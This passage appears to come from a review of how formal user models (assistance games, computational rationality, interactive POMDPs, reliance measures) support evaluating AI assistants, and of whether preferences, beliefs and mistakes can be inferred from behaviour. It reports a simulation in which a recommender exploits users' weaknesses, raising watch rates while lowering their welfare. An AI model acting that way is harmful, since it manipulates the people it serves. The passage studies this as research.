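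An evaluator could count only the conditions the person would still want met after such a correction. This requires knowing the person's reasons, which an expectation set doesn't contain. The evaluator could also easily mistake an unusual preference for an error. For example, the tourist may still want to cross the river after hearing about the metro because they like rivers.

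## Do rival formal frameworks cover the same ground?

An evaluator can't tell a tourist who likes rivers from one who hasn't heard of the metro without assuming something about how wishes and beliefs lead to choices. Human-aware AI uses one set of assumptions, and researchers elsewhere have built four mathematical frameworks on different ones. A fifth framework, from 2026, describes people and machines in the same vocabulary but has no equations.

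### A shared reward that only the user knows

In an assistance game, a person and a machine act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set this out in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). The game is a Markov decision process in which both players act and the reward depends on a hidden parameter θ, which stands for the person's goal. Both players know in advance how likely each θ is. A pair of strategies, one for each player, earns this score:

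Score = expected value of Σ γᵗ × R(state, person's action, machine's action; θ)

The discount factor γ makes later rewards count slightly less. Because the person and the machine share a reward, both benefit when the person teaches and the machine learns, so neither activity needs a separate reward.

The machine still has to work out θ from what the person does. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan treat ten kinds of feedback, from demonstrations to spoken instructions, as noisily rational choices. Each kind needs a list of the options the person had and a grounding function, which translates each option into robot behaviour so that the robot can compare the options' rewards. Someone who switches a robot off, for example, could instead have done nothing. The grounding function translates "off" into stopping now and "do nothing" into whatever the robot was about to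 do.

This goes wrong for the owner who stopped the tea robot because they didn't foresee the microwave. Suppose the robot thinks the owner is equally likely to like microwaved tea (worth 3) or dislike it (worth −3), and that stopping is worth 0. With β = 1, an owner who dislikes it has a 95% chance of pressing the button, and one who likes it has a 5% chance. After the press, the robot is 95% sure that the owner dislikes microwaved tea. But this owner likes it and pressed the button only because they expected cold tea.

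The robot could avoid the mistake by translating "do nothing" into what the owner expected the robot to do. If cold tea is worth −3 to both kinds of owner, both would press the button 95% of the time, and the robot would learn nothing about microwaves. Jeon and colleagues do this for one kind of feedback, punishment, which they treat as a preference for the behaviour the person had expected. So their formalism can represent M_h^R, but most of its entries don't use it.

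For years, researchers could solve assistance games only when there were a handful of possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Without seeing the house plan, the assistant predicts the goal and the person's next actions, then searches ahead for its own best move.

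Training it required a simulated person, and the researchers compared eight. Here are three of them next to real people building alone:

| Builder | House finished after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to maximise reward, with some randomness | 96% | 100% |
| Trained to imitate people | 17% | 71% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | 42% | 95% |

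The first builder approximates Boltzmann rationality and was by far the worst of the three at predicting what people would do next, which is direct evidence against using the Boltzmann formula as a default for long tasks. The third builder produced some of the best assistants, although its imitation data came from only five people in 18 sessions.

In a study with real players, the resulting assistant received an average helpfulness rating of 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained only to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human helper. Players also needed fewer building actions with the resulting assistant than when playing alone. But they saw their goal as a transparent blueprint laid over the game, so none of them had to work out what they wanted or put it into words.

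Besides leaving out unclear goals, the basic game contains only one person and has no variable for that person's false beliefs about what the machine can do. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) shows that several people with different wishes may have reason to mislead the machine. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that the machine's beliefs depend on the person's whole strategy. An action reveals a goal only to the extent that the person would have acted differently with another goal. A robot therefore learns more from someone walking on the grass if it assumes the person is teaching.

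### Mistakes as good choices under limits

Computational rationality is an attempt to derive the mistakes that noisily rational choice describes as random. *Computational Rationality as a Theory of Interaction* (Oulasvirta, Jokinen and Howes, 2022) assumes that users do what is best for them, given the limits of their minds and their experience of the task.

The formal object is usually a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the decision-maker can't see the whole state and acts on a belief about it. In *A Workflow for Building Computationally Rational Models of Human Behavior*, Chandramouli, Shi and colleagues (2024) divide the user's environment into two parts. The external part is the task and the device. The internal part is the user's own perception, attention and memory, which stand between the user and the device. The modeller specifies both parts and what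 the user cares about. A learning algorithm then finds a good policy for someone with those limits, and the model uses that policy to predict what the user will do.

The GOMS analysts at NYNEX had to write down each method operators used, and write new ones when a new procedure was introduced. By contrast, a computationally rational model of typing should predict how typists will change where they look and how often they check for errors when they get a new keyboard layout. Predicting such changes is useful for evaluating AI systems, because users adjust to those systems too. Howes, Jokinen and Oulasvirta (2023), in *Towards machines that understand people*, argue that a cooperative machine has to predict this adjustment as well as estimate the person's current state. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) uses computational rationality to link differences in how well people use AI explanations to cognitive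 limits, such as those on memory and attention, without assuming that one style of explanation is better for everyone.

*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models people who forget. Its simulated user remembers past observations imperfectly, forms the belief that would be correct if those memories were accurate, and acts well on that belief. Someone looking for a phone in a room where they never had it may be doing this. In simulations of a simple maze, the researchers' method worked out how forgetful the user was from fewer than 100 observed steps. An assistant could use this to decide whether the user needed a reminder or direct advice. But the researchers gave the method the maze and the general form of the forgetting in advance, and they tested it only on simulated users.

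An evaluator can use such a model to compare how much a user with given limits can achieve with different designs. Its main weakness is that the list of limits may be wrong. Chandramouli and colleagues warn that a model with wrong assumptions may fit the data well and still fail as soon as the situation changes slightly.

### Beliefs about beliefs, and what they cost

Two owners whose robot serves them cold tea may both believe that it can use the kettle and still react differently. One thinks the robot knows she likes hot tea, so she concludes that it is broken. The other thinks the robot believes she likes cold tea, so she corrects it. Zahedi and colleagues' seven models have no symbol for this difference in what the owners think the robot believes, but interactive POMDPs do.

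Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi proposed interactive POMDPs in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2011). In an ordinary POMDP, a belief is a probability distribution over states of the world. In an interactive POMDP, it also covers the other agent's abilities, preferences and beliefs, which can include beliefs about the first agent. Each agent maximises its own reward, and the rewards can differ. If there is no other agent, an interactive POMDP reduces to an ordinary one.

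The nesting makes these models very hard to solve. In *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014) replace each belief with a set of samples at every level of nesting. If each belief has 100 samples and each sample contains its own belief, one level takes 100 samples, two take 10,000 and three take a million.

Sampling also doesn't reduce the number of possible plans. With two actions and two possible observations per step, a complete three-step plan has to specify 7 choices, so there are 2⁷ = 128 plans. A five-step plan specifies 31 choices, which gives more than two billion plans. Each extra step more than squares the number, so faster computers can plan only slightly further ahead. Another method avoids some of this growth, but according to *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013), the size of its beliefs grows exponentially with how far ahead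 the other agent plans.

Evaluators may not need much nesting, since almost none of the players in Wright and Leyton-Brown's data reasoned beyond the second level. A bigger problem is that the framework specifies how an agent should pursue its own reward but has no standard for whether the other agent benefited from the encounter.

### Telling good advice from bad

The fourth framework has such a standard, but for a narrower situation, in which someone makes a judgement, sees an AI's recommendation and chooses between the two. Researchers often say that people over-rely on AI when they accept wrong recommendations. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that this definition mixes two problems, following the AI too often and following it in the wrong cases.

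Suppose the tea robot has a sensor that checks whether milk has gone off, and that the robot and its owner disagree on 100 mornings. On 60 of them the milk is cow's milk, and the robot is right 80% of the time. On the other 40 it is oat milk, which the sensor often misreads, and the robot is right only 30% of the time. Exactly one of them is right each morning, and each correct decision earns one point.

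- Always following the robot earns 48 + 12 = 60 points, and never following it earns 40. The better of these, 60, is the *rational baseline*.
- Following the robot on cow's milk and the owner on oat milk earns 48 + 28 = 76. This is the *rational benchmark*, the best anyone could expect to do with this information.
- The difference, 16 points, is what combining the two judgements could add.

Now suppose that the owner follows the robot on 80% of mornings, whichever milk it is. This earns 56 points, which is worse than always obeying the robot. The owner over-relies, since the benchmark follows the robot on only 60% of mornings. To find out how much this costs, we calculate the best possible score for someone who follows the robot on exactly 80 mornings. That person would follow it on all 60 cow's milk mornings and 20 of the oat milk ones, for 48 + 6 + 14 = 68 points. The loss then splits in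 two:

Reliance loss = (76 − 68) / 16 = 50%

Discrimination loss = (68 − 56) / 16 = 75%

The larger loss comes from the owner failing to tell good advice from bad. If we persuade the owner to trust the robot less, and they follow it on 60 mornings chosen at random, the reliance loss falls to zero, but the score also falls, from 56 to 52. Telling the owner that the sensor doesn't work on oat milk could raise the score to 76.

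Guo and colleagues applied this method to three published experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law school admission test with AI help. The original researchers suspected that explanations hadn't helped because they made people over-rely on the AI. People did follow the AI too often, but this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even a perfectly rational person would have gained little by adding their own judgement, so the experiment couldn't have shown much benefit from teamwork, whatever explanations people received.

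The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is different. If we treated each of the 100 mornings as unique, a "rational" owner could learn from the data who was right each time and score 100, which would exaggerate how much a real owner could have gained. Guo and colleagues' main results use this generous benchmark, but they reached the same conclusions after grouping similar cases.

The framework treats the AI's recommendation as given, so it misses problems that arise earlier, such as people leaving out symptoms in Bean and colleagues' study. It also measures users' failure to tell good advice from bad but doesn't represent the beliefs behind that failure. An owner who has never heard of the oat milk problem gets the same score as one who knows about it and doesn't care.

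### Two coupled control loops

Schrills and Franke (2026), in *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction*, describe the person and the machine as two control loops working on one task. A thermostat is the simplest such loop. It measures the temperature, compares it with a target and switches the heating on or off. Schrills and Franke call these steps the input, reference and output functions, and define a quality for each:

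- *Input adequacy* means that the person and the machine together have enough correct information for the task.
- *Reference consonance* means that their goals and methods don't contradict each other, even if they aren't identical.
- *Output operativity* means that each is able to act in a way that helps with the task.

People try to repair a loop when one of these is too low. For example, COVID-19 exposure apps commonly calculated risk from Bluetooth signals, the length of contact and likely infectiousness. Users added what the apps left out, such as whether everyone had worn a mask. An accurate message can also give people little to act on. Schrills and Franke compare "High tariff now" with advice to run the dishwasher at 22:00 and save an estimated €0.34.

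For each quality, they distinguish the actual level from the level the person perceives. For example, a robot's behaviour can make sense to its manager for the wrong reasons. They also sort items from existing questionnaires under the three qualities, which could help researchers compare studies that used different scales.

This makes the model a useful checklist, but it can't yet produce a score. Schrills and Franke call it a conceptual framework and a design heuristic, and say it is still unknown whether the three qualities are independent or predict behaviour better than existing concepts. Reference consonance also combines goals with methods. If an owner wants hot tea and expects it to be made with the kettle, a microwaved cup meets the goal but not the expected method, and a single rating would not show this.

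### One cold cup, four verdicts

The four frameworks give different results for the opening example of the cup of cold tea. The robot hands over the tea without saying anything. As before, microwaving it is worth 5. The new owner usually pours it away and gets 1.5 on average, while an owner who knows about the kettle gets 4.5. Suppose a short explanation from the robot would make the new owner act like the owner who knows about the kettle.

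In an assistance game, we compare the robot with the best robot for this owner. That robot would explain itself and earn 4.5 points, so ours lost 3 points by staying silent. But if we solve the game for an ideal owner, as in the original theory, the owner already knows what the robot can do and microwaves the cup, so the robot loses nothing by staying silent.

Under computational rationality, we ask whether pouring the tea away was sensible for someone in the owner's position. Suppose the owner thinks there is a 20% chance that the tea is worth saving. If saving it has a value of 5 and the effort of checking subtracts 2, checking is worth 0.2 × 5 − 2 = −1, so pouring the tea away is the better choice. If a label on the cup reduced the effort to 0.5, checking would be worth +0.5.

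In an interactive POMDP, the robot's best choice depends on its own reward. If its maker rewards it only for fast deliveries, it does best to hand over the cup in silence, even if it correctly predicts that the owner will pour the drink away. If the robot has the owner's reward, its best choice is the same as in the assistance game.

The reliance framework gives no result when the robot stays silent about a cup, because the robot has made no recommendation. If the robot had recommended the microwave and the owner had poured the tea away anyway, the owner would have under-relied on the robot.

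| Framework | What went wrong | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Assistance game | The robot didn't explain itself | How the robot communicates |
| Computational rationality | Checking the cup took too much effort | The effort of checking |
| Interactive POMDP | Possibly nothing, from the robot's point of view | The robot's reward |
| Reliance measures | Nothing they can score | Give advice first, then measure whether the owner follows it |

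### Which differences are only notation?

Some of these differences disappear if we rewrite one framework in terms of another. If we fix how the user behaves, finding the best assistant in an assistance game means solving a POMDP, as Laidlaw and colleagues explain. The fixed user can be forgetful or have false beliefs about the machine, so an assistance game can include a computationally rational user. We can also adjust Guo and colleagues' payoff. If sour tea bothers the owner much more than wasted milk does, we can penalize it more heavily.

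Other differences remain after any such translation. The table adds explicability, from human-aware AI, for comparison.

| Framework | Beliefs behind the verdict | How the user chooses | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicability | The user's | The user only watches | Expectation |
| Assistance game | Shared, except for the user's goal | Perfectly in theory, like a fitted model in practice | Welfare, as the user's reward |
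| Computational rationality | The user's | As well as their limits allow | Welfare, as far as the user can tell |
| Interactive POMDP | Those of whichever agent is deciding | In pursuit of their own reward, given their beliefs | The deciding agent's reward |
| Reliance measures | The evaluator's, based on many cases | In any way at all | Usually task performance |
| Integrated Information Processing | Both the facts and the user's impression | By correcting gaps between the situation and the goal | Three qualities without a formula |

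Changing whose beliefs we use can be enough to reverse a verdict. Checking the cup is worth −1 under the owner's beliefs, but 5 − 2 = 3 under those of an evaluator who knows that the tea can be saved. They agree on how much the tea and the effort matter, but disagree about whether the owner made a mistake. We can use the first number to predict what the owner will do and the second to work out what better information would be worth. Expectation Alignment also needs both kinds of belief.

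What we can infer from a user's actions depends on how rational we assume the user to be. Suppose the owner presses the off button when the robot plans to use the microwave. If the robot assumes the owner is reward-rational, it infers that they dislike the plan and never uses the microwave again. If it assumes they are computationally rational, it considers that they may not have been able to see where the plan was going, so next time it tells them before using the microwave.

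The choice of standard is the hardest to settle with mathematics. Someone preparing for the law school test could follow an AI's advice on exactly the right questions and get a perfect reliance score without learning anything. If they were there to learn, the session went badly. We could add learning to the payoff, but we would first have to know that the person wanted it. Meeting expectations isn't enough either, since an owner can expect cold tea and not want it.

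### Putting two frameworks together

Researchers have begun to combine these approaches. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, study assistants that suggest changes, for instance to a program, which the user accepts or rejects. As in an assistance game, the assistant doesn't know what the user wants. As in computational rationality, the user has limits, so a large change may be good but take too much effort to check:

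P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ × (gain − ρ × difficulty)))

κ is how decisively the user responds, and ρ is how much the difficulty of checking puts them off. In one of the paper's illustrations, the gain equals the size of the change, the difficulty is its square, κ = 1 and ρ = 0.5. The last column, calculated from the paper's formula, is the Fisher information, which measures how much the user's answer tells the assistant about ρ:

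| Size of change | Chance of acceptance | Information about ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 50% | 4.0 |
| 3 | 18% | 12.1 |
| 4 | 2% | 4.5 |

The assistant learns little from proposing a tiny change, which is easy to check whatever the value of ρ, or a huge one, which the user will almost certainly reject. The most informative change is one the user will probably reject. Zhu and colleagues prove that this holds quite generally, as long as difficulty eventually grows faster than the gain. In their simulations, an assistant that planned for what it would learn from each answer did better than simpler ones when checking was the main obstacle, though again no real users took part.

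Acceptance rates are therefore a poor measure of such an assistant, at least early on, because it would score highest by never suggesting anything ambitious. A rejection is also harder to interpret than in either framework alone, because the user may not want the change, or may want it but not have time to check it.

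## Can a user's preferences, beliefs and mistakes be told apart from behaviour?

An accepted proposal can be as hard to interpret as a rejected one. Suppose a user asks an assistant to write an invitation to the next team meeting, which is on Tuesday. The draft gives the day as Thursday, and the user sends it. They may have wanted to move the meeting anyway, they may have read the draft and wrongly believe the meeting is on Thursday, or they may not have read it. The log records the same click in all three cases, but in the first the draft served the user well, in the second it left them with a false belief, and in the third it contained an error they would have wanted to fix.

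Collecting more clicks may not help tell a user's preferences, beliefs and mistakes apart. A user model is identifiable if unlimited data of the available kind could single it out from all the others. Several theorems show that behaviour alone is not enough to identify a user model, and which extra assumptions would be enough.

### Three explanations of the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function and a planner. The planner turns any reward function into a policy and contains all the person's biases and blind spots. They assume that an observer already knows the person's whole policy, so further observation would add nothing. The observer then has to work out which planner and reward function produced that policy.

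Their first theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any policy. The one-line proof is that, for any reward function, we can choose a planner that produces the observed policy.

Take a user who sends short drafts unread and rewrites long ones. Let R give one point for doing exactly this and nothing for doing anything else. Here are three explanations that fit perfectly:

| Explanation | How the user chooses | Reward for sending a short draft |
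|---|---|---|
| Maximises R | Takes the action with the highest reward | 1 |
| Minimises −R | Takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 |
| Follows a fixed rule | Sends short drafts and rewrites long ones, whatever the reward | 0 |

In Balog and Zhai's formula, the probability of each interaction is the same under all three explanations, but its reward differs. An evaluator can therefore predict this user's clicks without knowing whether the user benefits from sending short drafts.

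All three explanations look contrived. A more realistic one is that the user wants correct invitations and trusts short drafts too much. People usually rule out contrived explanations with Occam's razor, which favours the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Any explanation needs enough code to produce the policy, and the three in the table need only a few more lines, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. The realistic explanation has to add facts that the policy doesn't contain, such as how much a wrong date matters to the user.

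This argument has two weak points. The length of a program depends on the programming language, so the proof assumes a "reasonable" language in which a few basic operations are short. And the claim that realistic explanations are longer is only a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support by describing how complicated human biases are. But part of the result doesn't depend on the conjecture. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward takes very little code, so simplicity can't distinguish an explanation, however realistic, from the version with both signs reversed.

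However an assistant acts on its guess about a person's preferences, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes its regret (the shortfall from the best it could have done) at least half of the largest regret possible.

### Assumptions that observation can't supply

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Noisily rational choice is one such assumption, but they consider it too strong because it leaves out systematic bias.

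Their example is a poker hand. Alice calls with a full house, and Bob could hold only one hand that beats it. She may want money and think that Bob's winning hand is unlikely. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the winning hand. The two rewards are exact opposites and lead to the same call. We could watch Alice play other hands, including some where she knows Bob's cards. That would convince most of us of one explanation or the other, but only because we assume that she wants the same thing each time and acts sensibly on what she knows.

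People often agree about each other's motives, so they must share many of these assumptions. Gorman and Armstrong (2022) give examples in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*. One is that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is bad. Another is that moral values matter more than matters of taste. Gorman and Armstrong think writing out a full list by hand would take far too much work.

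An evaluator of one system may need only a few assumptions about its users. It seems safe to assume that people who send invitations want their guests to come on the right day, but much less safe to assume that people like whatever they watch. Gorman and Armstrong show this with a simulated recommender that picks one of 1,000 videos each day. A simulated user's chance of watching to the end depends equally on how well the video suits their preferences and how well its tricks, such as cliffhangers, match their weaknesses.

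In a simulation, a recommender that knew both users' preferences and their weaknesses got them to finish about 77% of its videos, compared with 46% for one that always chose the video the user would like best. But the first recommender gave users an average reward of about −2.4, which is worse than the 0 they would have got from doing something else, while the second gave them about +3. An evaluator who treated watching a video as liking it would therefore rank the two recommenders the wrong way round. The simulation shows that such a reversal can happen, but not how often it does, because the researchers chose the formula for the users' reward.

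### Beliefs, rewards and patience

Maybe we can rule out the strange planners by assuming that people plan well, given what they believe. Economists usually assume this in dynamic discrete choice, the study of sequences of choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares that field with machine-learning research on inferring rewards from behaviour. Even with this assumption, behaviour can't determine a person's rewards, beliefs and discounting together. In a task with 10 states and 2 actions, a complete policy provides 10 numbers, but the rewards, beliefs and discount factor contain about 200.

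The same problem appears in a much smaller example. Suppose reading a draft takes one point of effort, and an error that the user doesn't catch causes trouble later. Then:

Value of reading = chance of an error × cost of an error × weight on later events − 1

| User | Believed chance of an error | Cost of an error | Weight on later events | Value of reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the assistant | 1% | 50 | 1 | −0.5 |
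| Hardly minds errors | 10% | 5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Thinks mainly of today | 10% | 50 | 0.1 | −0.5 |

If choices are noisily rational with β = 1, each of these users reads 38% of their drafts, so we can't tell them apart however many of these choices we observe. If 10% of drafts really contain errors, we should warn the first user and can leave the second alone. It is harder to say what would help the third, who knows the risk and will probably regret taking it.

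If we know the other numbers, we can calculate the belief. Suppose the user's employer immediately deducts 50 points for every error. Someone who reads 38% of drafts must think that 1% of them contain errors. Rawat and Rust give an example from tennis, where Anderson and colleagues recovered what professional players believe about how the direction of a serve affects their chance of winning the game. To do this, the researchers had to restrict the form the beliefs could take, and they could safely assume that a server wants to win. The same calculation would be possible for a quiz with a cash prize, but not for a conversation about whether to change jobs.

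Economists often do the reverse and assume that people's beliefs match the true probabilities ("rational expectations"). This is a poor assumption for evaluating AI systems, because it rules out the misunderstandings an evaluator is looking for. For the first user in the table, it would replace the believed 1% with the true 10%, and the inferred cost of an error would be 5 instead of 50. Someone who trusts the assistant too much would look like someone who doesn't mind errors. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travellers' choices, similarly warns that a learned reward can reflect beliefs and constraints that the model leaves out.

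An analyst can sometimes detect a false belief by comparing choices with outcomes. *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility* (2018) describes how to find the beliefs that could justify a choice and compare them with how often each outcome follows it. For example, if a user considers missing an error 50 times as bad as having to read a draft, sending one unread makes sense only if they think the chance of an error is below 2%. If 10% of the drafts they send unread contain errors, their belief is wrong. The analyst still needs to know how much errors matter to the user.

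### Good fits that make bad predictions

Knowing someone's beliefs and patience still doesn't determine their reward. Suppose a user sends drafts unread because a colleague reviews them. The user could read the draft first instead, in which case it goes straight out. These two reward functions fit this behaviour equally well:

| | Sending unread | The colleague's review | Reading first |
|---|---|---|---|
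| Reward A | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Reward B | 4 | 0 | 3 |

While the colleague is there, sending drafts unread earns 4 in total under either reward, so the user does it. If the colleague leaves, the user would start reading drafts under A, because reading earns 3 and sending unread earns 0. B assigns the value of the colleague's review to the click itself, so sending unread would still earn 4 against 3 for reading, and the user would not change.

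We can produce such rewards without limit. For any function h that assigns a number to each state, this reward leads to the same behaviour as the original:

New reward = old reward + γ × expected h(next state) − h(current state)

In the example, γ is 1 and h is 4 while the draft is under review and 0 otherwise. This ambiguity remains however rich the data is, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses. Economists usually remove it by assuming they know the reward for one action in every state, such as zero for leaving. Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong assumption can produce a model that fits past behaviour perfectly but predicts future behaviour badly. We can even get a perfect fit without learning anything about what the person wants, by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often they choose it.

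Some predictions are the same whichever model is right. If a shorter draft makes reading worth 5 instead of 3, A and B both predict that the user will read it first. Rawat and Rust cite proofs that this holds for whole classes of predictions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) applies a similar idea to beliefs. It studies the set of actions an agent might take in a new situation under any account of its beliefs that fits its behaviour. An evaluator could likewise compute the verdict under every user model that fits the data. If the verdict is always the same, the evaluator doesn't need to know which model is right.

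### Changing the situation

In the review example, giving the colleague a week off would show whether A or B is right. Rawat and Rust cite a general version by Cao and colleagues, who prove that observing someone in two environments can determine their reward up to a constant, if actions have different enough consequences in the two. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2018) shows how to learn about someone's patience by varying something that affects their future but not their present. For example, we could tell users that errors will be found next month instead of tomorrow, and see whether they read less.

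Two changes would separate the three explanations for the wrong invitation. One makes the date in the draft impossible to overlook, and the other shows the user the team calendar as well.

| Why the user sent it | Date in large print | Large print and the calendar |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to move the meeting | Sends it | Sends it |
| Believes the meeting is on Thursday | Sends it | Corrects it |
| Didn't read it | Corrects it | Corrects it |

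Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies to these experiments. Cao and colleagues' proof assumes that the person chooses in a known way, and the table assumes that people correct mistakes they know about. Without any such assumption, a planner could produce any behaviour in any environment, so observing people in new environments wouldn't help to tell their preferences, beliefs and mistakes apart.

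Another option is to make sure that people check. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) considers people paid to review AI output, who may simply approve everything. It proposes combining bonuses with random audits, set using a model of how reviewers respond to incentives. In one test, simulated reviewers put in only 25% to 75% of the effort the model predicted, but they still did some real checking, and the results were more precise than those of methods that ignore incentives. A fairly inaccurate user model may therefore be enough for an evaluator who only wants people to check.

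### Users who are still learning

The users discussed so far have settled tastes and habits. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer watching someone who is still finding out what they like, such as a person trying different kinds of film.

If we assume only that a person's average loss, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero, an observer can find the person's favourite option but not how they rank the rest. Someone who watches only thrillers may like all films equally or find everything except thrillers unbearable. Both tastes produce the same viewing history, but the difference matters a great deal when there are no thrillers left.

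The observer can easily find the favourite by assuming it is whatever the person watched last. If each film is worth between 0 and 1 point and the person's choices lose 15 points in total over 100 films, the observer's guesses lose at most 16.

The observer can learn more if the person's choices settle into a noisily rational pattern with a known β, because the noise contains information about their second and third preferences. Suppose someone watches thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10%. With β = 1, thrillers are worth ln(60/30) ≈ 0.69 more to them than comedies, and comedies ln(30/10) ≈ 1.10 more than documentaries. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that such estimates converge on the truth if the person learns fast enough, but the guarantee gets weaker the more rarely the person chooses something.

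The model assumes that people experience the reward of each choice. This is reasonable for films, since viewers usually notice when they are bored, but not for a host who never finds out that guests came on the wrong day because they were too polite to mention it.

### How accurate must the model be?

Any model of how people choose will be slightly wrong. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask whether slight errors in the model lead to only slight errors in the inferred reward. They prove one discouraging result and one encouraging result.

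The discouraging theorem covers tasks with continuous actions, such as how far to turn a wheel. For any dataset and any assumed model, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, and whose most likely actions are those in the dataset, but whose reward the observer infers with a squared error more than half the largest possible. Hong and colleagues construct this person by changing only the probabilities of the exact actions in the dataset. For example, someone with a particular taste in tea would also be unusually likely to pour exactly 183.2 millilitres, which happens to be the amount the observer saw. Such people are possible, but they are not much of a practical concern.

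The encouraging theorem needs two assumptions. First, there must be a single reward that best explains the data, which sets aside all the ambiguities described above. Second, both the person's real behaviour and the assumed model must be "strongly log-concave" in the reward. Roughly, this means that as someone's taste for something grows, the probability of any given action can rise and then fall, but can't fall and then rise again. With θ for the numbers that define the reward, the result is:

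Expected squared error in θ ≤ (2 / c) × average difference between the real behaviour and the model

The constant c measures how sharply the probabilities peak. The difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, averaged over the situations the person encounters.

The squared error therefore grows at most linearly with the difference. With c = 0.5 and a difference of 0.02, the squared error is at most 0.08, so the error is at most about 0.28. Halving the difference lowers this bound only to 0.2. To halve the bound, we have to make the model four times as accurate.

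The second assumption can also fail for ordinary reasons. A user may discard the assistant's draft either because the meeting hardly matters to them or because it matters so much that they prefer to write the invitation themselves. The probability of discarding the draft then first falls and then rises as the meeting becomes more important. Hong and colleagues give a different counterexample, involving navigation. They warn that someone who relies on the bound when its conditions don't hold could make terrible inferences without noticing.

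There is also a proven bound for people with false beliefs about what their actions do, but it is too loose to be much use. With five actions, rewards of up to 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, it multiplies the error in the person's beliefs by 1,000. Even a belief error of 0.01 allows a difference of 10 between behaviour and model, so the bound gives almost no information about the reward.

Their experiments are more reassuring than this bound. In simulations of people who underestimated the role of chance, cared too much about the near future or were still learning the task, small differences in behaviour led to small errors in the inferred reward. The experiments also used data from 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to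 imitate them, then inferred the pad's position using a series of models between near-perfect play and the imitation. The inference became more accurate as the model got closer to the imitation.

In this test, the researchers had the advantage of knowing the true goal. But the goal was a single number, and the "real" behaviour came from a program trained on the pooled data of 10 people. The result is decent evidence that ordinary human clumsiness doesn't cause the problem described in the discouraging theorem. We can infer little from it about errors in a model of someone asking for medical advice, where the goal has many parts and nobody knows the right answer.

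### When the standard model is far off

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied larger errors. They simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness, optimism and an illusion of control, and had an observer infer each person's reward. When the observer wrongly assumed that people choose rationally with some random error, its inference could be worse than its initial guess. The biases did far less damage to the inference when the observer modelled them correctly.

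In one of their examples, a short-sighted person in a small grid world goes to a nearby reward because they can't see far enough ahead to notice a bigger one. An observer who assumes noisily rational choice thinks the person considered both, and concludes that the small reward must be worth nearly as much as the big one.

People's biases can even make their preferences easier to infer, provided the observer models those biases correctly. In a driving simulation with four possible sets of preferences, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whatever they wanted. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would go off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. The observer typically gave the true preferences a probability of about 50% after watching the short-sighted driver, compared with 25%, the same as guessing, after watching the far-sighted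 one.

These results are compatible with those of Hong and colleagues, whose theorem guarantees small errors only when the model is close to the real behaviour. Someone who can't see beyond the next few steps doesn't behave much like a noisily rational planner. In many cases, assuming the right kind of bias, even with the wrong strength, worked much better than assuming noisily rational choice. All these people were simulated, because the researchers would have had no independent way of knowing what real people wanted.

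An evaluator may get no warning that its assumptions about how people choose are wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that the method still produces a well-defined reward in that case, but the reward may not be theirs.

### Options the user never saw

The model can also be wrong about which options the user was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because they didn't notice the cheap ones. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they like flashy packets and high prices.

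The robot can even infer the exact opposite of the truth. Suppose a user who prefers short drafts sees two, of three and five pages, and picks the three-page one. The evaluator wrongly thinks the options were one, two and three pages. Let each page be worth either −1 or +1 to the user, with even odds at first and β = 1:

| Options the evaluator assumes | Probability that the user likes long drafts |
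|---|---|
| 3 and 5 pages (the truth) | 12% |
| 1, 2 and 3 pages | 88% |
| 1, 2, 3 and 5 pages | 56% |

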